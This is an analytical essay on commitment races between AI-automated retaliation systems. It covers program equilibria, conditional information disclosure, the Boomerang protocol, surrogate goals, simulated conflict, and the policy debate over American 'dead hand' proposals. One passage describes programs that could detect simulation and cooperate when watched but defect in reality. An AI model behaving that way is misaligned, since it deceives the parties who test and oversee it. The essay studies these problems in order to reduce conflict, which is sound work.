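A conditional commitment makes one side's action depend on what the other has committed to. Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit to a "conditional choice", according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021). Computer programs make a stronger version possible, because a program can take another program's code as input.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

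Tennenholtz had the players submit programs instead of moves. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes the proposed program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched loses at least 2 instead of 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium.

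A natural rule for Chicken is to read the other side's rule and stand firm only if the other side will not. A side that follows this rule yields to a rival that always stands firm, avoiding the −100 for a collision. Against a rival that always yields, it stands firm and scores 1.

When two such rules meet, A's answer depends on B's, which depends on A's. Two outcomes fit both rules: A stands firm and B yields, or the reverse. The rules don't determine which one occurs. If each program runs the other to find out, the other runs a copy of the first, and the chain never ends.

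Designers of such programs know this problem. Formal versions of the game often assume that every program halts, or assign a default move, such as defecting, to any program that does not (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) does so). In Chicken, a default of standing firm would lead to a collision.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The simulations form a chain that ends when one program cooperates outright, and the rest copy it. In Chicken, each program instead does the opposite of the one it simulates, so the move alternates from one level to the next. The table shows several ways to end the chain, using the standard payoffs.

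| How the chain ends | Chance of a collision | Average payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|
| After a time limit, stand firm | 100% | −100 |
| After a time limit, yield | 0% | 0 |
| Each program has a 1% chance of yielding outright | About 25% | About −25 |
| The same, but both sides use the same random numbers | About 50% | About −50 |
| A shared coin toss picks who stands firm | 0% | 0 |

The fourth row shows why the rules need a tie-breaker. Two identical rules that receive identical information must give the same answer, but in Chicken, either side can win peacefully only if the answers differ. With the coin, the rules can have A stand firm on heads and B on tails.

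The tie-breaker does not stop a rival from cheating. If A's rule allows yielding, B can submit "always stand firm" and win every time. Even the safe time limit has this weakness. B could secretly change its default from yielding to standing firm, and A would still yield when time ran out, so the race to commit would start again over the default.

A could use Tennenholtz's punishment and stand firm against any rule except the agreed one. B would then have no reason to cheat, but a harmless difference in B's rule could start a war. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. That mistake turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with two retaliation systems it might turn a compromise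 into a payoff of −100.

More robust programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate in return, whatever language it is written in. In its review of earlier work, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that these programs do not need identical code but may still be exploitable. It also reports that agents that can simulate each other may use this ability to make new threats.

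The order of moves also matters. In a program game, each side submits its rule before reading the other's. If B can read A's rule before writing its own, it will look for a rule that beats A's. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how fear of being exploited this way could keep commitments rigid. Two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before learning the other's demand. Each could promise to withdraw if the demands clashed, but might refuse to, because a rival that saw the promise would demand more.

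If only one state adopts a conditional rule, it gains some safety but loses some bargaining power. It will not collide with a rival that has visibly committed first, but a rival that can read the rule has a reason to commit first. The rule is most useful when both sides fear a collision more than losing the dispute.

### Revealing secrets only to a rival that has bound itself

Rivals that can read each other's rules may still go to war if each is hiding facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

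Suppose Country 2's army would win 20% of the time if it were weak and 60% if it were strong, and that war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. A weak Country 2 would accept 10% of the territory, and a strong one would insist on at least 50%. If Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, it keeps an average of 78% of the territory's value by offering 10%, and 50% by offering half. It therefore makes the low offer, and the two countries fight whenever the army is strong.

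In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength, but the inspectors who assess its army would also discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack. So Country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

The solution is a device that discloses information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. Country 2 would open its bases only if Country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point and to accept an agreed division. With the numbers above, any division that gave a strong Country 2 between 50% and 70% would leave both countries better off than war would.

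DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include every one that wastes nothing, but also many others, so the devices do not determine a division, and the two sides still have to agree on one.

The devices also face a circular problem, because each waits for the other to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve it with programs that have a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking further. A shared source of randomness makes both programs do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but by DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula, if the chance is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

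The programs must not be able to detect whether they are running for real or inside another program's simulation, because otherwise a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. This condition would be hard to meet for a retaliation system, which might detect a simulation by the lack of live data from its radars.

Like Country 2, a state with an automated retaliation system has a secret to protect. It would like to prove that the system is on and what would trigger it, but the proof might reveal where its antennas are. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of two AI agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would release only the permitted facts and delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. A state could adopt such a device alone fairly safely, since a rival without one would learn almost nothing, but the device would not help until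 the rival adopted one too.

### The Boomerang protocol

Another way to prevent a collision is to give both sides time to discover that their commitments conflict. Under a proposal called the Boomerang protocol, every commitment has a mandatory trial period during which its owner can withdraw it. It is as if a steering wheel thrown out of a car window came back once, like a boomerang, and the driver could choose whether to catch it.

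The protocol needs a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, to record when each side publishes its commitment. Before the trial period ends, each side submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Only the side whose commitment becomes binding later may make its decision depend on the other side's.

Suppose that A publishes a commitment to stand firm on Monday, and B publishes one on Tuesday before hearing about A's. Both commitments have a 30-day trial. By Thursday each side knows about the other's commitment, and B can submit the decision "withdraw if A does not". A keeps its commitment, B's lapses, and B yields. In the earlier model, a three-day delay in learning of the other side's commitment could create a 26% risk that both sides committed. With the trial, the same delay still leaves 27 days to withdraw.

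The protocol fixes the length of the trial because, if either side could end its trial early, both would race to do so. The first side whose commitment became irrevocable could force the other to withdraw. Before the deadline, each side might also try to leak a decision to stand firm. To prevent this, the protocol allows anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline to cancel the commitment, so a side that told its rival would let the rival cancel it.

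Submitting a sealed decision very quickly could also signal that a side probably does not intend to withdraw. The proposed solution is to accept sealed decisions only after part of the trial has passed. The sides would still race to publish first, which the proposal allows in the hope of confining the hurry to the beginning. Racing to publish is much less dangerous than racing to switch on a machine, because a government that publishes a badly written rule has 30 days to correct it.

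An additional rule lets the sides improve on a hasty result. In one example, if Bob swerves, Alice will win 10 and Bob will damage his car, losing 20. Bob offers to stop the car, declare Alice the winner and pay her 1 if she withdraws her commitment. This raises Alice's payoff from 10 to 11 and Bob's from −20 to −1. Alice can accept safely because her withdrawal takes effect only if Bob remains bound by his promise.

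The protocol does not force the second side to withdraw. A ruthless B could keep its commitment and hope that A would back down, or accept a collision to build a reputation. The secrecy rule also has a loophole. A side could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to submit it in sealed form, so that nobody could use the announcement to cancel the decision.

A rival can easily exploit a state that follows the protocol alone by switching on an irrevocable system outside the registry while the state's commitment is still in its trial period. The state's best response is then to withdraw. The author thinks the hardest part is getting everyone to use the same registry. Participants might penalise commitments made elsewhere, but somebody would have to face the consequences of penalising a nuclear power. A blockchain could prove when a government published its rule, but it could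 not stop the government from wiring its missiles to a different rule.

### Making failed bargaining less destructive

The designs so far try to stop the two sides from making incompatible commitments, whereas a safe Pareto improvement reduces the damage when they do. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players jointly change the representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies or changing how the representatives value outcomes.

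The improvement is safe because everyone benefits however the representatives would have played the original game. The players therefore do not need to agree on a fair division or predict who will win, but they must make some assumptions about how different games are related. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives two examples: that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and that removing a strategy that is always worse than another does not change how they play.

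One example is a surrogate goal, where an agent creates a successor that still cares about what the agent valued, but cares slightly more about something new, so that a threatener will target the new thing. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's main port unless A gives up a disputed strip of sea worth 20. A's automated system gives in 95% of the time. If it refuses, B carries out the threat, and A loses 100 and B loses 10. On average, A loses 24 and B gains 18.5.

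Now A programs its system to treat an empty test range as though it were the port, so that when B threatens the range and demands the same strip, the system gives in just as often. If B loses only 9 by destroying the range, it will prefer to threaten the range. B's average gain rises slightly to 18.55, and A's average loss falls to 19 because, when A refuses, B destroys the empty range instead of the port.

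However, A's leaders do not actually care about the range. If they have an override, they will use it to make the system refuse B's demand, since they would lose 20 by giving in and nothing by losing the range. B will expect this and threaten the port again. The surrogate goal therefore works only if B can verify that A's system is programmed to treat the range as valuable and that nobody can overrule it. A state could adopt such a goal on its own, but it would have to give up the override that protects it against false triggers.

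Another example is simulated conflict. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If both claim the strip, a war would do 100 of damage to each side, and A has a 60% chance of winning, then a real war leaves A with an average of −88 and B with −92, while the simulation leaves them with 12 and 8. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two historical precedents: single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

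Simulated conflict belongs to a wider class that the agenda calls renegotiation. Each side adds a clause to its original plan that applies when the rival has the same clause. If the plans clash, each side proposes a less destructive outcome, and they carry it out if the proposals match. In one of the agenda's examples, A demands half of the control over a future AI's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With the clause, both still make their demands and fail to agree, but they then struggle for control without anyone setting off the device.

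For two retaliation systems, the clause might replace a strike on cities with a strike on a remote range. Each system would keep its original rule against a rival without the clause, so deterrence against that rival would not change. This design is attractive because neither side has to concede anything before the clash.

### The incentive to cheat

A simulation cannot make the loser hand over the strip. If B loses and refuses, A must either let B keep the strip, which is worth 0 to A, or fight a real war, which is worth −88, so A will let B keep it. B would give up the strip only if A's system were bound to fight after a refusal, so preventing the war depends on another automatic threat. Both sides would also have to give the simulation honest information about their forces, although each would like to look stronger than it is.

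Making a clash less harmful can also encourage each side to demand more. When a clash means real war, A should claim the whole strip only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below about 18.5%. When a clash means a simulation, A expects 12 even if B also claims the whole strip, so A should always claim all of it. If A's leaders got used to doing this and then met a rival that had refused the simulation, their higher demands could cause a real war.

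The Center on Long-Term Risk expects rivals to agree to a simulation only if they can be confident that taking part will not lead the other side to demand more. One possible condition, which it calls participation independence, is that A demands the same amount whether or not B takes part. A stricter condition is that this amount must also be what A would have demanded if its designers had known beforehand that B would not take part. A's designers might make it demand 60% in either case because they expect B to take part, when they would otherwise have chosen 50%. A would then meet the first condition but not the second.

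To check either condition, B has to know what A's system would have done in a situation that never arose. B cannot learn that by watching A's forces, and may not be able to learn from the current code what A's designers would have written under other circumstances.

The two sides may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. A would prefer a simulated war, which it wins 60% of the time, and B would prefer to toss a coin. If they insist on different methods, they face the original bargaining problem again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes conditions under which each side would choose to take part despite these problems. Neither side would then end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The paper also proves that renegotiation does not guarantee anything better than this minimum.

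For nuclear rivals, this limit would still be valuable. Giving in completely over the strip is worth 0, compared with about −90 for a war. But the conditions include knowing precisely how each program would respond to other programs, and each side must believe that rivals who opt out will not bargain harder against it. According to the agenda, one version of the 2024 method also offers a fallback without asking for enough in return, which invites exploitation. The group thought it could repair this but had not formally confirmed the repair.

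A hasty government might make any such agreement impossible by building a system that cannot accept new instructions. The agenda warns that early AI systems or their human overseers could do this by accident. A state could keep agreement possible by allowing its system to adopt a less destructive response if the rival's system provably did the same. The state could add this clause without first settling its dispute or trusting its rival.

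### Experiments with agents that commit

Learning agents can discover cooperative commitments without being given a rule, at least when something enforces those commitments. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents in games with three stages. Each agent proposed its own action, saw the others' proposals and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment enforced the plan if all the agents committed, but if any refused, each chose its action freely.

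In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation with a probability close to 1, which brought their combined payoff to −2, the best possible total. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to about 0, so their cooperation depended on enforcement rather than trust in each other. Agents that learned independently and agents that could sign contracts to pay each other both ended up defecting, for a combined payoff of −4.

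In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single move would benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments that lasted several turns, the agents learned to alternate, so each gained 1 over every two turns. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the rate of agreement stayed above 99% with two, three, five and ten agents.

These results support the idea that enforceable joint plans help selfish agents cooperate. They provide little evidence about commitment races, because the main experiments did not include Chicken and no agent could bind itself alone while its rival was still deciding. A more relevant experiment would add Chicken and unilateral commitments, delay the news of each commitment, and compare immediate commitments with ones that had a trial period. It should also include games in which the environment sometimes failed to enforce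 a plan.

There is less evidence about language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they understand safe Pareto improvements. Its agenda links to a preliminary example but gives no failure rate. In the group's experience, current models are mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, even when given substantial background material.

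### What rivals would have to show each other

The more a design depends on the rival's commitments, the more the two sides have to reveal to each other or entrust to a third party.

| Design | Useful if one state adopts it alone? | Must the rival be able to read the code? | Is trusted enforcement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, delay or launch limit | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional rule | Partly | Yes | No |
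| Conditional disclosure | No | Yes | A secure way to exchange code |
| Boomerang protocol | No | Enough to check that the system obeys the registry | Yes |
| Surrogate goal | Yes, if the rival can verify it | Yes | No |
| Simulated conflict | No | Yes | Yes, to make the loser comply |

Rival militaries cannot read each other's code and have no enforcer they both trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their devices need more transparency than today's institutions or AI systems have. Hammond and colleagues report that there are not yet practical applications for agents that read each other's code. A government that published its code would still have to prove that the published program controlled its missiles and would not be replaced later.

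Cryptography could help with part of this. Hammond and colleagues discuss methods for proving that a program produced a particular output without revealing everything about the program. Such a proof could not rule out a second control line to the missiles, so inspectors would still have to visit the sites where the wires ran.

Some delays require much less trust because they are physical. If a state stores its warheads a day's drive from its missiles, no software change can make it possible to launch the warheads within an hour, and inspectors can count them without learning what would trigger a launch. The rival would still worry about hidden warheads, and the state would worry that an attack might destroy the road between the warheads and the missiles.

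## Why states would or would not automate retaliation

Safer designs matter only if some state wants to automate retaliation in the first place. Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States may have to. They set out the idea in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), treating Perimeter as a precedent, and returned to it about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. (The worked numbers in this section are invented.)

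### The American proposals

Lowther and McGiffin worried mainly that the United States would have too little warning of an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the country. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. In that time the warning system has to detect the attack, the president has to choose a response and somebody has to send the order. An enemy that expected to strike before the order was sent might be tempted to attack.

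Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in peacetime how to respond to an attack. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response that best matched those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would find the closest match and authorise the response itself. In their later article, they suggest that a president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, hoping it would hold back.

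Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that the American system would not necessarily wait for one, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons. This would expose it to the kind of error that Petrov caught in 1983. To guard against errors, Lowther and McGiffin would have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and would bring in a person if the algorithms disagreed.

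In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin also described three other ways to deal with shrinking warning time. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries to push them into arms control talks. They saw drawbacks in all three, and wrote that the loss of decision time concerned them more than which remedy the country chose.

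### What the critics replied

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien argued that the threat had changed little. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives leaders more warning than an ordinary ballistic missile because it is slower over a long flight, although it is harder to tell where it will land. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not an air base in Nebraska. Soviet submarines could already have fired cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien did not discuss hypersonic cruise missiles, the source of the six-minute figure, but Lowther and McGiffin described adversaries' versions as still in development in 2019.

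O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have reliable information. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors, and during a war it would attack the sensors and the communications that link them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien replied that there is no ambiguity in Go about which pieces are on the board. Michael Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated attacks, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

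Lowther and McGiffin answered part of this objection in a later article. They wrote that the United States already collects a lot of sensor data, which could be used to train algorithms for narrow tasks such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. But a launch is easier to recognise than an attack, and several algorithms that receive the same corrupted data may make the same mistake.

Even manual mode carries the risk that a president with six minutes to decide and a recommended response on the screen will defer to the machine. Pilots deferred in a similar way in a study that Field describes. They said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence, but in simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers that there had been other evidence when there had been none.

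O'Brien's last objection was that nobody can hold a computer accountable. Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, voters could hold the president responsible for the list of responses, but no person would have decided which scenario a particular attack matched. O'Brien preferred cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, backup communications and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", with instructions for the captain in case the government no longer exists.

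Lowther and McGiffin objected to relying on a second strike because it means accepting many American deaths in the first. However, an automatic launch would only fire American missiles before the enemy destroys them in their silos. It would not stop the missiles already on their way. Automation would therefore save cities only by deterring the attack, which submarines that can retaliate a day later also do. A six-minute warning is a strong reason to automate if a surprise strike could prevent retaliation altogether, but otherwise the president can wait.

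The proposal does not seem to be winning support in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) favours using AI to understand how crises escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions are likely to outweigh the benefits. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in June that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

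### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz told Field in 2019 that a country with a secure second-strike capability could probably absorb some loss of warning time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he predicted more generally that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed.

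Suppose an attacker is deterred only if the chance of retaliation is above one third. A state with well-hidden submarines has a 90% chance of retaliating under human control, and automation would raise that to 95%. The attacker is deterred either way, so automation would only add the risk of a false trigger. A second state, whose leaders and missiles are easy to hit, has a 20% chance of retaliating without automation and a 70% chance with it, so it needs automation to deter the attack.

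Horowitz suggests that confidence in existing forces may be one reason senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear operations. Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation if they see themselves as highly vulnerable. Horowitz presents these as expectations and says it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

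He adds that autocratic leaders might welcome machines because they distrust their own soldiers, who could disobey an order to launch. These leaders may dislike delegating power to anything, but a machine could reduce the number of people between them and the weapons. North Korea could therefore have two reasons to automate.

Confidence in a second strike removes only one motive for automation, however. Kahn's president may have plenty of surviving missiles and still not want to fire them. If an attacker thinks a country is 95% likely to be able to retaliate but only 20% likely to be willing, the chance of retaliation is 19%, which is too low to deter a gain of 50. More submarines could raise the first figure by at most five points, but automating the decision could make the second almost irrelevant. A state with very secure forces might therefore still automate to convince others that it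 would fight for an ally or to keep conquered territory, as in the survey scenario about Estonia. Horowitz's argument is more convincing for attacks on a homeland, where rivals have less reason to doubt a country's willingness to retaliate.

### Leaving a rival able to retaliate

If fear of losing the ability to retaliate would lead a state to automate, its rival may be able to prevent automation by making the state feel safer. In the example above, the vulnerable state would no longer need the machine if its chance of retaliating under human control rose from 20% to 40%. The rival could help raise that chance by giving up a system for tracking the state's missile launchers, or by not building one.

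The rival would benefit too. If the machine had a 0.5% chance of a false trigger each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be 9.5%. If a war means a loss of 100 for the rival, its average loss from false triggers would be 9.5. Tracking the launchers might let the rival destroy many of them early in a deliberate war and reduce its loss from 100 to 60. That reduction outweighs the added risk of accidental war only if the chance of a deliberate war over the same period is above about 24%. A rival that wants to attack would not accept the trade, but one that mainly fears war probably should.

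Lowther and McGiffin's idea of stationing missiles near an adversary would give that adversary good reason to automate retaliation. They credited this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the American Pershing II missiles in Europe were also among the reasons Soviet leaders feared decapitation, and Perimeter entered service two years before the treaty. Lowther and McGiffin's other alternative, striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, would also give a rival good reason to automate.

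If a rival mainly fears losing its leaders and communications, as the Soviet Union did, reassuring it means sparing those as well as its missiles. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States did something like this after learning about Perimeter, using its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. They cite no document for this, and former senior officials told Thompson they had never heard of Perimeter, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

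Better technology could make such reassurance harder. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. Horowitz is more doubtful. An attacker that found a mobile launcher would still have to pass on the location and get a weapon there before the launcher moved. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, so they would struggle to follow submarines.

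But whether a state automates depends on what its leaders fear, and they may be more pessimistic than Horowitz. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence. This suggests that even large arsenals may not make leaders feel secure.

### War games with hacked command systems

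In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game in which players might lose control of their nuclear weapons. It had 580 players in 115 teams, most of them in person, at universities, military colleges and other institutions. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. In the first scenario, the rival seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

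The researchers randomly told teams that they could hack the rival's nuclear command system, that the rival could hack theirs, both, or neither. The hack would probably work and would stop the victim from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams then wrote a plan for each scenario.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Every team that used them could hack its rival. Of the teams that could hack but not be hacked, 21% used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that could also be hacked. None of the teams that could only be hacked used them, and many of their players said the danger of being hacked had made them more cautious.

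Fear of losing command, by contrast, led many of the teams that the rival could hack to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or plan to automate it. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the rival used nuclear weapons or if the team's country lost the war. Both threats were meant to deter the rival, but the second had a very broad red line, since people can disagree about when a country has lost a war.

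These plans support Horowitz's argument, because they came from teams that doubted they could retaliate. But Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams chose full automation, and in some plans it is unclear whether a machine or an officer would decide. The game also made automation look more attractive than it might in reality, because the hack was close to a worst case and no player faced the real risk of a machine launching by mistake. Only about 16% of players said they had nuclear expertise.

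The teams never played against each other, but their plans suggest what might have happened if they had. In the first scenario, one team authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear retaliation if the rival successfully attacked its command system, and planned to tell the rival about this. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that could hack but not be hacked, and 92% of those that could also be hacked, chose to attack the rival's command system. Many players thought this was less escalatory than their other options. If the commanders' authority had stayed in force in the second scenario, most of these opponents would have crossed the red line unless the warning had changed their minds.

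The finding may not apply to every kind of cyber threat. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider writes that beliefs about when and why cyber operations create nuclear instability are full of contradictions.

### Leaders' reluctance to give up control

Real leaders seem less willing than these players to bind themselves. In *Untied Hands* (2025), Reiter argues that states prefer to keep the option of avoiding an unwanted war, even if this makes their threats less effective. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, always signed alliance treaties whose wording let members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Reiter also rejects Schelling's view that the small Western garrison in Berlin was meant as a trip wire.

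In the book's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter applies his argument to computers and concludes that states are deeply averse to letting a computer carry out a commitment to go to war. He also concludes that no state has done so, not even the Soviet Union with Perimeter. He is probably right that no government has given up the final decision, although conflicting accounts of Perimeter leave some doubt.

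Reiter also argues that crises are much less likely to escalate uncontrollably than some commentators suggest, because governments that want peace can usually secure it. He cites the recent clashes between India and Pakistan, and those between Iran, Israel and the United States. In each case, he writes, neither side wanted to escalate and both had the means to prevent it. An automated system without an override would remove some of those means. Crises that ended safely are therefore evidence that human control works, but they don't show that automated systems would be equally safe.

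The players and the historical leaders may differ less than they seem, because leaders who fear losing command can delegate to officers before turning to machines. *Pre-delegation in Nuclear and Cyber Scenarios* notes that for centuries, naval commanders sailed with orders for what to do when they could not communicate with their governments. The Cold War arrangements of both superpowers also suggest that a frightened government would probably delegate to people first. It would have more reason to choose a machine if it distrusted its officers or thought they would have no time to act.

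### Pledges to keep humans in control

Horowitz gives the United States, China, Britain and France as examples of countries that have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. His examples do not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The table sets out the four commitments.

| Commitment | Made by | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | A "human in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Defense Department policy |
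| Working paper on responsible practices, July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Use of AI in key nuclear decisions | Paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over nuclear weapons | Public agreement between two leaders |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States | Effect of AI on nuclear safeguards | Policy statement in a law |

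The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 became law on 23 December 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Section 1638 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). One of these safeguards is the principle that executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section does not provide for inspections, reporting duties or penalties.

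Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode seems to conflict with this principle, because the machine would carry out a decision the president made months or years earlier. A supporter could reply that switching the system to automatic is a positive human action, and the text does not rule this out. Section 1638 also applies only to AI, and a simple circuit that launches when seismometers register an explosion and a radio link goes dead would arguably not count as AI. The posture review is stricter because it requires a human regardless of the technology used, but a later administration can replace the review.

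All these commitments are hard to verify because, as Horowitz notes, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. He also expects states that feel insecure about their second-strike capability to be less willing to sign an agreement on human control. The pledges may therefore come mainly from states that had little interest in automation anyway. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese agreement a valuable first step and say much work remains.

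Even an unverifiable pledge could slow a commitment race if the rival partly believed it. In the earlier example, a government deciding whether to test its machine for 30 days did better to wait if it thought the chance of its rival committing first was below about 47%. A pledge that lowered this estimate from 60% to 40% would make the government wait. A public promise of human control would also make it more embarrassing for a president to announce a switch to automatic retaliation during a crisis.

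The four commitments in the table deal with nuclear weapons and do not restrict automated conventional or cyber retaliation. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed, covers military AI more broadly, but Horowitz describes it as a start on shared norms, not a ban. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary on the website AI Frontiers, argues that policymakers neglect more realistic threats because they fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons.

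Automated cyber retaliation could be one such threat. The United States and China could each adopt it without breaking their promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If an automated cyberattack then disabled part of the other side's nuclear command system, an officer with orders like those in the war game could respond by launching nuclear weapons, and both governments would still have kept that promise.
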